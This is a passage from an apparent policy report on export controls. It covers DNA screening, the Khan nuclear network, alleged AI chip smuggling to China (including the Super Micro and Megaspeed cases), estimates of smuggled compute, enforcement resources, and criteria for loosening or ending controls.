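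DNA companies don't depend on so few suppliers. Governments could require makers of synthesis machines and chemicals to sell only to companies that screen, but there are more of these makers, and some of their products have many other uses. Legally requiring every DNA company to screen, and testing compliance with surprise orders, is therefore more important than improving screening at companies that already do it well. The requirement would have to apply in most countries where DNA companies operate, because a small tube of DNA is easy to mail.

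## Detecting diversion and smuggling

A buyer who plans to pass controlled goods on will usually give the seller acceptable answers, so some goods leak however carefully companies screen. *Diversion* means sending an item to a user or use that the rules don't allow. It usually follows one of three patterns:

- A company that exists mainly on paper orders the goods and poses as the end user.
- A working business in a third country takes delivery and sends the goods on.
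- A buyer receives the goods lawfully and resells them later, when the seller is no longer watching.

Sellers and officials often notice diversion because the buyer doesn't fit the order. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an order in October 2023 for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a company in Thailand. Prosecutors allege that the three people behind the order meant the chips for China. The server maker found it odd that nobody from the Thai company was copied into the emails, while someone from a firm in China was. The chipmaker then couldn't verify the end user, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 one of the three allegedly tried again with the same server maker, using a second Thai company, and failed again. Prosecutors charged all three in March 2026.

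Resale is harder to notice. NVIDIA sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, as Tom's Hardware points out, so the chipmaker may never deal with the final user.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology for about sixteen years, starting with a 1987 deal with Iran. Iran and North Korea received designs and equipment. Libya ordered most of an enrichment plant and also received uranium and weapon design documents. Workshops and trading companies in several countries, including Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, made or forwarded the parts. Many suppliers saw only a small part of the operation. Malaysian police reported in 2004 that people at one factory had believed its parts were for the oil and gas industry.

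In 2003, American and British agencies tracked the cargo aboard the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. In October its owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December. The seizure was probably not the only reason, since Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. Libya then showed inspectors what it had bought, which exposed the suppliers, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The officials who searched the ship also missed a container, which reached Libya in March 2004.

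The agencies waited about three years after they discovered the Libyan shipments. This let them learn more about the network, but its customers kept receiving goods. The case also showed that some of the countries where middlemen worked had weak export controls on this kind of trade, or none.

The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to ban non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the export, transit, brokering and financing of related materials. A committee reviews states' reports but can't punish a state that does little. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010. Also in 2004, the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked its members to control unlisted goods if they know a buyer wants them for a weapons programme.

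Chip controls have no equivalent of Resolution 1540. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, so American investigators can act only against people and companies outside China.

### The chip prosecutions

The largest American case concerns servers widely reported to be made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while falsely claiming to be the end user.

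The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the amount smuggled is the value of everything the company bought. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the company lacked the capacity to store or use what it ordered.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish the guilt of the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026), and the manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant.

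GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* counts about six American smuggling cases, including one against a Texas ring accused of handling $160 million of chips. Epoch AI reads the plea deal in that case as indicating that 1,776 H100s reached China, which would be worth well under half that sum.

In August 2026, Taiwan also charged nine people over 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. One of them worked for NVIDIA, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. NVIDIA's chief executive had argued in 2025 that such systems were too big and heavy to smuggle. The company requires site inspections for high-end servers, but GZERO Media reports that local salespeople, who gain from approving a sale, were often responsible for them.

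### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest suspected diverter that prosecutors have not charged. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), American authorities began investigating it in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA put it on an internal "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List.

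The rule behind that listing cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diversion, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports. The listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the company denies wrongdoing. Alibaba calls the listing of its Singapore unit, Apex, "erroneous", according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

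The main evidence of diversion is a gap between the number of GPUs imported and the number found. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while NVIDIA found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or at a site NVIDIA didn't visit. The New York Times found shipping records for more than $800 million of equipment sent to Megaspeed after NVIDIA's block.

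CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites a much larger figure from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips reached Chinese companies through firms linked to Megaspeed's former chair. That estimate comes from people close to her, and no court has tested it. Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba, but such rentals were generally lawful before November 2026, so having a Chinese customer is not in itself a sign of smuggling.

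Observers disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, points out that the department left out the designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods, although most NVIDIA chips come from Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. If so, the listing's main effect is that officials will now refuse Megaspeed's licence applications by default.

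### How many chips have reached China

Three groups have published estimates. The earliest is in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The other two are in *H100-equivalents*, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. The ranges below are 90% intervals reported by Epoch AI.

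| Estimate | Period | Method | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Number of sellers in China × sales per seller | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | CNAS figure for 2024, projected through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Average of diversion cases and the resale market | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

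The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the resale half of its own.

The other half of Epoch AI's estimate starts from cases that prosecutors or journalists have made public, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Let *A* be that total, *q* the share that really reached China, and *d* the share of all smuggling that comes to light. Then, roughly,

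smuggled total = *A* × *q* ÷ *d*.

If half of the alleged chips arrived, the total is about 176,000 when 80% of smuggling comes to light, 564,000 at 25% and 1.4 million at 10%. Epoch AI's own results for this half are close, running from 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000. So the range is wide mainly because of *d*, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25% for *d*, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

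The Super Micro servers and Megaspeed's missing chips account for about nine-tenths of the case total, and both cases remain partly or wholly unproven. Epoch AI therefore counts only part of each. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and its figures stop at the end of 2025.

### Signs that leakage is growing

Outsiders can look for signs of smuggling in resale prices. Smuggled chips have sold in China for about 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, according to Epoch AI. If smuggling gets easier, this mark-up should fall while the number of chips on offer rises. A falling mark-up alone is weak evidence that smuggling has become easier, because demand for smuggled chips may have dropped instead, as it seemed to in July 2025 when the United States again allowed sales of the H20.

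The number of chips for sale is hard to measure. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Public purchasing records give firmer evidence of individual sales. GZERO Media reports that Chinese universities and research institutes were still acquiring restricted NVIDIA chips in November 2026.

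If a country imports far more chips than its data centres can house and power, and doesn't report re-exporting the rest, that is a stronger sign of diversion. Comparing imports with capacity revealed Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Construction delays can cause the same gap, so it matters most when it persists.

Published models can also carry traces of the chips that produced them. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, and the exact numbers depend partly on the chip. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* looked for remnants of these numbers in published weights. It found that the traces in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which need a licence for export to China. Traces in earlier models from the same companies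 match an older generation. The method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The match is good evidence that the companies used Blackwell chips, though strictly it identifies only the hardware that started each model. It doesn't show where the chips were, and the companies could have rented them lawfully in Malaysia or elsewhere. Investigators would also need the records of foreign data centres to tell smuggling from lawful renting.

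### Staff, budgets and stalled cases

In fiscal 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of $191 million and fewer than 600 staff, while the United States exported about $2.1 trillion of goods. The budget, about nine cents for every $1,000 of exports, had to fund licensing as well as enforcement. The purchases in the Super Micro case were worth thirteen times the bureau's annual budget. A single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for fiscal 2026.

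The comparison with total exports overstates the task, since most goods need no licence and a few big customers buy most AI chips. NVIDIA could also do more of the checking. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance, according to The Business Times.

More staff would not help if senior officials hold back cases. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, four unnamed people say that dozens of Commerce Department investigations into NVIDIA chip smuggling nearly stopped in 2025. One put the number at 50 or 60. Investigators reportedly began taking cases to the FBI instead. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls the claims of interference "completely false".

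The public record doesn't settle that dispute, but it does show that the department added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision thirteen months later. More than 100 companies flagged as security risks were waiting, and the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

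### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees of a server maker or shipping company may see signs of diversion long before an inspector does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people 10% to 30% of the fines collected if their original information leads to a successful case. The bureau would have 120 days to set up a secure way to report, and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not punish staff for reporting lawfully. The Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

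The rewards could be large. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay the bureau $300 million over sales to Huawei, and an informant in a similar case would receive $30 million to $90 million. But the reward depends on the money officials collect, so it would attract employees of large companies with assets in the United States much more than people who know about a foreign shell company that can vanish without paying. The 60-day deadline would also make it harder to drop a case quietly, but it would add work for a small staff.

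Supporters of the bill sometimes rely on weak numbers. Its sponsor's office cited at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave the same figure in congressional testimony in 2025. He attributed it to journalists who interviewed the smugglers in 2024 and saw evidence that the smugglers provided.

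### How much leakage a regime can bear

A nuclear regime can tolerate almost no diversion. The world has roughly 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and one significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, is about 0.002% of it. A loss of 3% would be enough for more than a thousand bombs.

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock. Smuggling weakened the controls on chips but did not defeat them, since even with the smuggled chips China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power, not counting what its companies rented abroad.

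Diversion and smuggling shorten the delay that controls add. If they multiply a country's computing power by *r*, the country reaches a given capability about ln *r* ÷ ln *g* years sooner, where *g* is again the factor by which the compute required falls each year. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025.

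| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's computing power multiplied by | Delay lost if *g* = 6 | Delay lost if *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.2 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 660,000 | 1.6 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 1.6 million | 2.3 | 6 months | 9 months |

A loss of three months is serious because the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leading models in hacking by only four to seven months. The loss would be minor if the controls gave a lead of several years.

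The table assumes that smuggled chips increase every developer's computing power proportionally, but a few well-placed shipments can have a larger effect than the average. Unemployment Labs estimates that each of the Blackwell training runs needed roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months. Together, the five runs it measured would have needed fewer than 10,000 chips at once, equivalent to about 3% of Epoch AI's middle estimate. This is a minimum, because the developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Still, smugglers could supply a competitive training run with a small fraction of the chips they have probably already moved.

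Enforcement can do the most to protect a lead by targeting large shipments, which are also the easiest to notice because the chips need buildings and power. Small sales are much harder to stop. One Chinese vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time, several times the number needed to run one copy of a large model.

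## Judging the results and deciding when to loosen

How much leakage matters depends on how much delay the control added in the first place. Officials who want to judge a regime therefore have to estimate that delay and set the costs against it. They can do this in five steps:

1. State the aim precisely enough that it could turn out to have failed. It should name the excluded actor, the capability and a date.
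2. Estimate when that actor would have gained the capability without the control, and compare this with when it did. The difference is the *added delay*, the part of the time bought that the control itself produced.
3. Measure the leakage. The actual date already reflects it, so officials shouldn't subtract it again, but it tells them whether better enforcement would help.
4. Look for substitutes that buyers developed because of the control, since these shorten later delays.
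5. Count the harm to the regime's own side, such as lost sales, weaker products and resentful allies.

The second step is the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the control. No country outside the controls resembles China closely enough in size, wealth and skill to serve as a comparison. Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't work well either. The controls on AI chips began in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared and set off a worldwide rush into AI, so either event could explain what changed afterwards. Forecasts made before the controls can serve as a baseline, but forecasters often have a policy to promote.

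### Why only ten states have built the bomb

President Kennedy spoke of 15 to 25 nuclear states in March 1963, while he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. By the end of the 1970s, at most eight states had built a nuclear device. Kennedy's figure is a poor estimate of what would have happened without supply controls in particular, because he was warning about what might happen if governments did nothing. Vermeer writes that dozens of countries could have built or acquired the weapons.

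In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), the political scientist Philipp Bleek counts about 31 countries that took at least tentative steps towards the bomb. Seventeen of them started a dedicated programme and ten finished one. Of the 21 that stopped short, 14 did so before starting a dedicated programme. The difficulty of getting fissile material may have discouraged some of these 14, but governments that give up so early probably have other reasons too.

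The record of 17 nuclear weapons programmes seems to favour supply controls. Jacques Hymans (2012) reports in *Botching the Bomb* that all seven countries that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 1974, so the timing fits the view that controls slowed the later programmes. Hymans, however, blames leaders who managed their programmes badly and interfered with their scientists. The early group also included the world's strongest industrial powers, which would have been faster under any rules.

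Other scholars emphasise alliances. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that states in lasting conflicts were more likely to seek the bomb and states under a great power's protection less likely. Bleek and Lorber (2014) reached a similar result in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*. A protector can also threaten to withdraw its support if an ally pursues the bomb. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions because the United States threatened to withdraw its forces.

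Researchers can easily miss a policy's effect. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions stopped countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear programmes. The countries that went ahead and suffered sanctions were the ones least likely to give in. Sanctions seem to have a poor record because a count of sanctioned countries leaves out most of the successes.

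Two failed French sales help separate the effects of supply and demand. In the 1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. Under American pressure, the South Korean sale collapsed in 1976 and the Pakistani sale in 1978. South Korea relied on American troops for its defence, and its programme faded. Pakistan had no comparable protection against India and pressed on with Khan's centrifuges. Losing the French supplier contributed to stopping South Korea's programme, but it only diverted Pakistan, which lacked South Korea's other reasons to stop.

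The two cases are consistent with the statistical studies, but they are too few to settle the question. Alliances and lack of demand are probably the main reasons so few states have nuclear weapons. Supply controls slowed the minority of states determined to build them, which gave diplomacy, sanctions or a change of government more time to work.

### The effect on Chinese AI

The chip controls have had several stated aims. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire says the aim is to maximise the American advantage by making it harder for China to develop or run AI models at scale. Senators often describe a narrower aim, which is to keep American technology from the Chinese military. A shortage of chips for running models might serve both aims, but a four-month delay in a new model might not satisfy either.

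Chinese developers themselves report a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek has repeatedly called this its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, according to McGuire. The next month Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told a conference in Beijing that the gap with the United States may be widening, GovConWire reports. These statements are useful because companies rarely advertise their weaknesses to customers, but a developer has a reason to exaggerate a shortage if it hopes for state support or looser American rules.

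The published models show less of a gap. DeepSeek's V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on competitive coding tests, though DeepSeek conceded that V4 trailed the best closed models in general knowledge, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Open-weight models also lagged by about as much on average in early 2026 as in the years before. This steady lag makes it hard to claim that the controls opened a large gap, but it doesn't show that they failed, since Chinese models might have caught up completely without them.

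AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* separately assesses two policies that people often judge together. It concludes that limits on chipmaking tools significantly slowed the growth of China's chip industry. Limits on the chips themselves did not stop Chinese laboratories from producing highly competitive models, but may have made it harder to offer those models to many users.

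Investment fits the same pattern. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and he attributes the difference mainly to China's lack of chips. But Chan, the Brookings researcher, told Congress in April 2026 that the causes included the controls, the weakness of Chinese chips, and Chinese companies' much poorer access to capital. If capital were the main limit, selling China more chips would change little.

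For the largest companies, money now looks like a smaller problem than access to good chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 desktop chips, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Companies that offer that much for a second-rate substitute would probably buy good chips if they could. A start-up without their revenue may still lack the money.

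### Substitutes and the claim that controls backfire

Critics argue that scarcity taught Chinese engineers to do more with less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings article suggesting that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress in this way, and warnings that Chinese firms would design American parts out of their products. CEPA, a Washington research institute, describes a study which found that American controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. The study is evidence that firms responded to the controls, but firms can innovate more and still remain behind.

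The formula for the wait shows how much faster efficiency would have to improve for a control to backfire. An actor with a tenth of the necessary budget waits about 15 months if the compute required falls sixfold a year. A control that doubles the price of compute adds almost five months if efficiency keeps improving at that rate, but it shortens the wait if it raises the yearly improvement to more than about tenfold. A control that makes compute ten times as expensive shortens the wait only if the yearly improvement exceeds 36-fold.

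Severe controls are unlikely to backfire, but weak or leaky ones might. Published estimates of the yearly improvement in efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold, so nobody can tell whether the controls have raised it from 6-fold to 10-fold. Chinese developers also publish many of their efficiency methods, which American companies can then use.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for another kind of response. They counted *forks* of software projects related to language models. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes in order to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the chip controls. After 2022, Chinese research also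 shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

The effect is small in absolute terms, about one extra fork per project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. China was promoting open-source software years before the controls, and its companies had commercial reasons to give models away. If the controls did contribute, though, they worked against another of the regime's aims. Chip limits that slow Chinese companies a little but encourage them to publish weights would give terrorists and criminals more capable models sooner.

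Controls also create a protected market for Chinese suppliers. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, reports that Chinese customers cut off by export controls form relationships with local suppliers and buy more from foreign firms that the controls don't cover. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53% in early 2025, though stockpiling ahead of tighter rules could explain part of that.

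### The cost to American suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American firms whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The firms stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but struggled to replace them. In the twenty days after the controls were imposed, the firms' shares fell 2.5% relative to what the wider market's movements would predict, which reduced their combined value by about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank loans also fell.

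The $130 billion measures what investors expected to lose, not lost revenue. The longer-term fear is that lower sales leave less money for research, which leads to worse products and still lower sales. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls this a possible "death spiral" but notes that the affected firms kept their capital spending stable. Another CSIS study, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found no harm to innovation across thirty firms.

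NVIDIA's recent results show that the controls cost it less when other customers are waiting for chips, because most sales lost in China are then made elsewhere. China provided 20–25% of its revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed sales of its Hopper chips to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of revenue, yet total revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

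The controls may become more expensive for companies. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres could cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). NVIDIA answered that its backlog of orders would prevent any effect. The controls will cost much more if demand elsewhere weakens, and companies that make less sought-after products don't have such a backlog.

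### The H20 and H200 reversals

American policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times in twenty months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The United States requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again |
| August 2025 | NVIDIA agrees to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the much stronger H200 |
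| January 2026 | The Commerce Department sets the conditions, and Beijing tells customs agents to block the chips |
| April 2026 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick says NVIDIA hasn't sold a single H200 to China |
| July 2026 | Chinese officials reportedly tell some companies that they may buy limited numbers |
| November 2026 | The United States tightens its rules on rented chips, and NVIDIA stops shipping Hopper chips to China |

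The January conditions required independent testing in the United States and capped sales to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government also charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. The cap protects American buyers, but officials didn't base it on how much computing power China would gain.

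Beijing's import approvals turned out to be the tighter limit for much of 2026. CNA reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large imports. Together they had almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s. NVIDIA gave no reason for ending its shipments.

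Meanwhile, the price of a server with eight H200s in mainland China had tripled within a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). The American and Chinese governments were both restricting supply while demand was growing quickly, so the price can't show how much of the scarcity came from American controls. Without China's restrictions and the growth in demand, a rise like this would suggest that the American controls were working.

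### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would take part of this decision away from the President. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. That version set two thresholds for chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower threshold and couldn't send chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution, but the President could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

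David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill because it would limit the President's freedom to bargain. By November the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to foreign data centres but still hadn't endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Eastland reports that the version congressional leaders accepted aims to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200. Like the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, the ban depends on the annual defence bill, which was still pending in early December 2026. If the President signed the bill at the end of December, the ban would run until at least late June 2028.

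The ban would have little immediate effect on supply because Trump had already refused to allow Blackwell sales and NVIDIA had stopped shipping the older chips. It would mainly prevent this administration from trading away Blackwells in negotiations with China. Supporters consider that the purpose of the act, since the H200 decision followed trade talks.

### Dependence or scarcity

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that shutting American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors, because Chinese developers who can buy NVIDIA's chips keep writing software for them, which makes it hard for Huawei to find customers. He argued that a ban would give Huawei a huge market without having to compete with NVIDIA for it. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security made a related argument for the H200 decision, saying that controlled sales would strengthen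 the American technology ecosystem.

Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei is not close to replacing NVIDIA. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026, a very generous assumption, those chips would provide about 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA's output that year. He also warns that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. David Feith of the Hudson Institute adds that Huawei's newest chip still lags behind NVIDIA's H100, from 2022.

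These supporters also say that the controls would have achieved more with better enforcement. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman listed smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access as ways around the rules (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, Huang accepted that people were smuggling NVIDIA's chips into China but said the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

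Both sides can explain most of the record so far, so evidence that they expect to differ on is more useful.

| Finding | Expected if sales keep China dependent | Expected if scarcity slows China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese investment in domestic chips when American ones are on sale | Falls | Stays high |
| Lag of Chinese models on private tests after the November 2026 rule | Stays the same or shrinks | Grows |
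| Huawei's output of working chips compared with Chinese demand | Catches up because of the ban | Stays far short |
| Chinese chips in other countries' data centres | Displace American ones | Remain rare |

The first finding would test Huang's argument most directly, but Beijing has prevented a clear test by limiting imports whenever Washington allowed sales. CNA reports that Beijing also wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running models. This counts against the argument as a guide to policy, because American sales can't keep China dependent if its government refuses to depend on them. The H20 episode probably strengthened that refusal by showing that Washington could suddenly stop sales.

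Beijing's behaviour is awkward for supporters too. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. China then got permission to buy better chips and held back most of those purchases as well. Beijing may have been bargaining for Blackwells, or it may accept a slower AI industry now in exchange for independence later.

The second finding should be available during 2027. Supporters can blame any disappointing result on enforcement, so they need to say in advance what successful enforcement would achieve. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Chinese companies rented a great deal more abroad. If officials stop most of the smuggling and most of the foreign rental for a year and the lag on private tests is still about four months, scarcity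 matters much less for training than supporters believe. A lag of a year or more would be strong evidence for their view.

At present the supporters have the better case on chip supply, and Huang has the better case on Chinese motives. These questions can be settled separately. A government could sell older chips to reduce Huawei's market while still denying China the tools to make its own. The evidence that controls slowed China is strongest for the tools.

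### When to loosen or end a control

Three changes can each justify loosening a control. The first is foreign availability, which the US Export Administration Act of 1979 sensibly defined as a foreign supply of goods of comparable quality, large enough to make the control ineffective, so one impressive foreign product doesn't qualify by itself.

The H200 didn't meet the standard for loosening controls in December 2025, although concern about Huawei as a competitor was part of the reason for allowing sales. According to McGuire, Huawei didn't plan to release a chip better than the H200 until late 2027. His comparison with NVIDIA's worldwide output overstates the shortage a little, because Huawei only has to supply China. But the large orders for desktop chips suggest that Chinese demand was far from satisfied. Allowing the sales may have made sense as part of a trade deal, but in that case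 officials should have weighed it as a concession.

The second change is that no useful threshold remains, because everything the regime wants to prevent has become possible with uncontrolled goods, as happened with many military uses of supercomputers. Officials should check each purpose separately. For example, chip limits may no longer keep a dangerous hacking ability from a small group but still limit how many copies of a model a state can run.

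The third change is that defences are in place. A control can still be effective but no longer be worth keeping, because the harm it prevents has become manageable. For hacking, officials could measure the share of vulnerable systems that have been patched. For biological weapons, they would want to see that screening of DNA orders has been tested and that vaccines can be produced quickly.

Officials who are unsure can loosen in steps. They could license a limited amount of computing power, watch what buyers do with it for six months, and then decide whether to license more. They can't recall chips they have let a company sell, but chips go out of date in a few years, so a mistake does limited damage. A mistaken release of model weights is permanent, so the evidence for releasing them should be stronger.

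### Expiry dates

Controls tend to outlast the reasons for them, as the first supercomputer limit did. If a control has an expiry date, it ends unless somebody makes the case for keeping it. The 18-month term in the AI Overwatch Act could work this way. The SAFE Chips Act, a Senate bill of December 2025, would also have extended existing restrictions for a limited period of more than two years, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

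A known date also helps allies and companies plan. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable position from Washington, and that its chip policy has been erratic. A ban that lasts 18 months and then faces a public review is more predictable than one a president can reverse after a summit.

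The main argument against expiry dates is that the target can wait for them. A Chinese company that expects to buy Blackwells in mid-2028 may postpone a costly switch to Huawei, which would suit Washington, or it may build up money and staff for when sales resume. Sellers also know exactly when to lobby. A fixed date could also fall at a bad moment, such as just after someone discovers a dangerous new ability.

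Expiry dates in American export law have had little force. The Export Administration Act lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001, but presidents kept its controls in place under emergency powers. The act also required officials to renew foreign policy controls every year, and renewal became routine. An expiry date works better if the law forbids extension by emergency order and requires officials to publish their evidence before renewing a control, along with their estimate of the delay it would add and what would change their minds.

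### Five regimes compared

The evidence on supercomputers and DNA screening is better for leaks and substitutes than for delay. For instance, American computers reached two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences in 1996 and 1997, but the shipments don't show how much the laboratories gained from them. The entries on added delay are judgements, and the one for nuclear weapons includes only the effect of supply controls.

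| Regime | Aim | Added delay | Leakage | Substitutes | Harm to own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Keep the number of nuclear states small | Probably years for determined states with weak industry | Khan's network and Iraq's undeclared programme | Small centrifuges that states can build themselves | Resentment of unequal terms |
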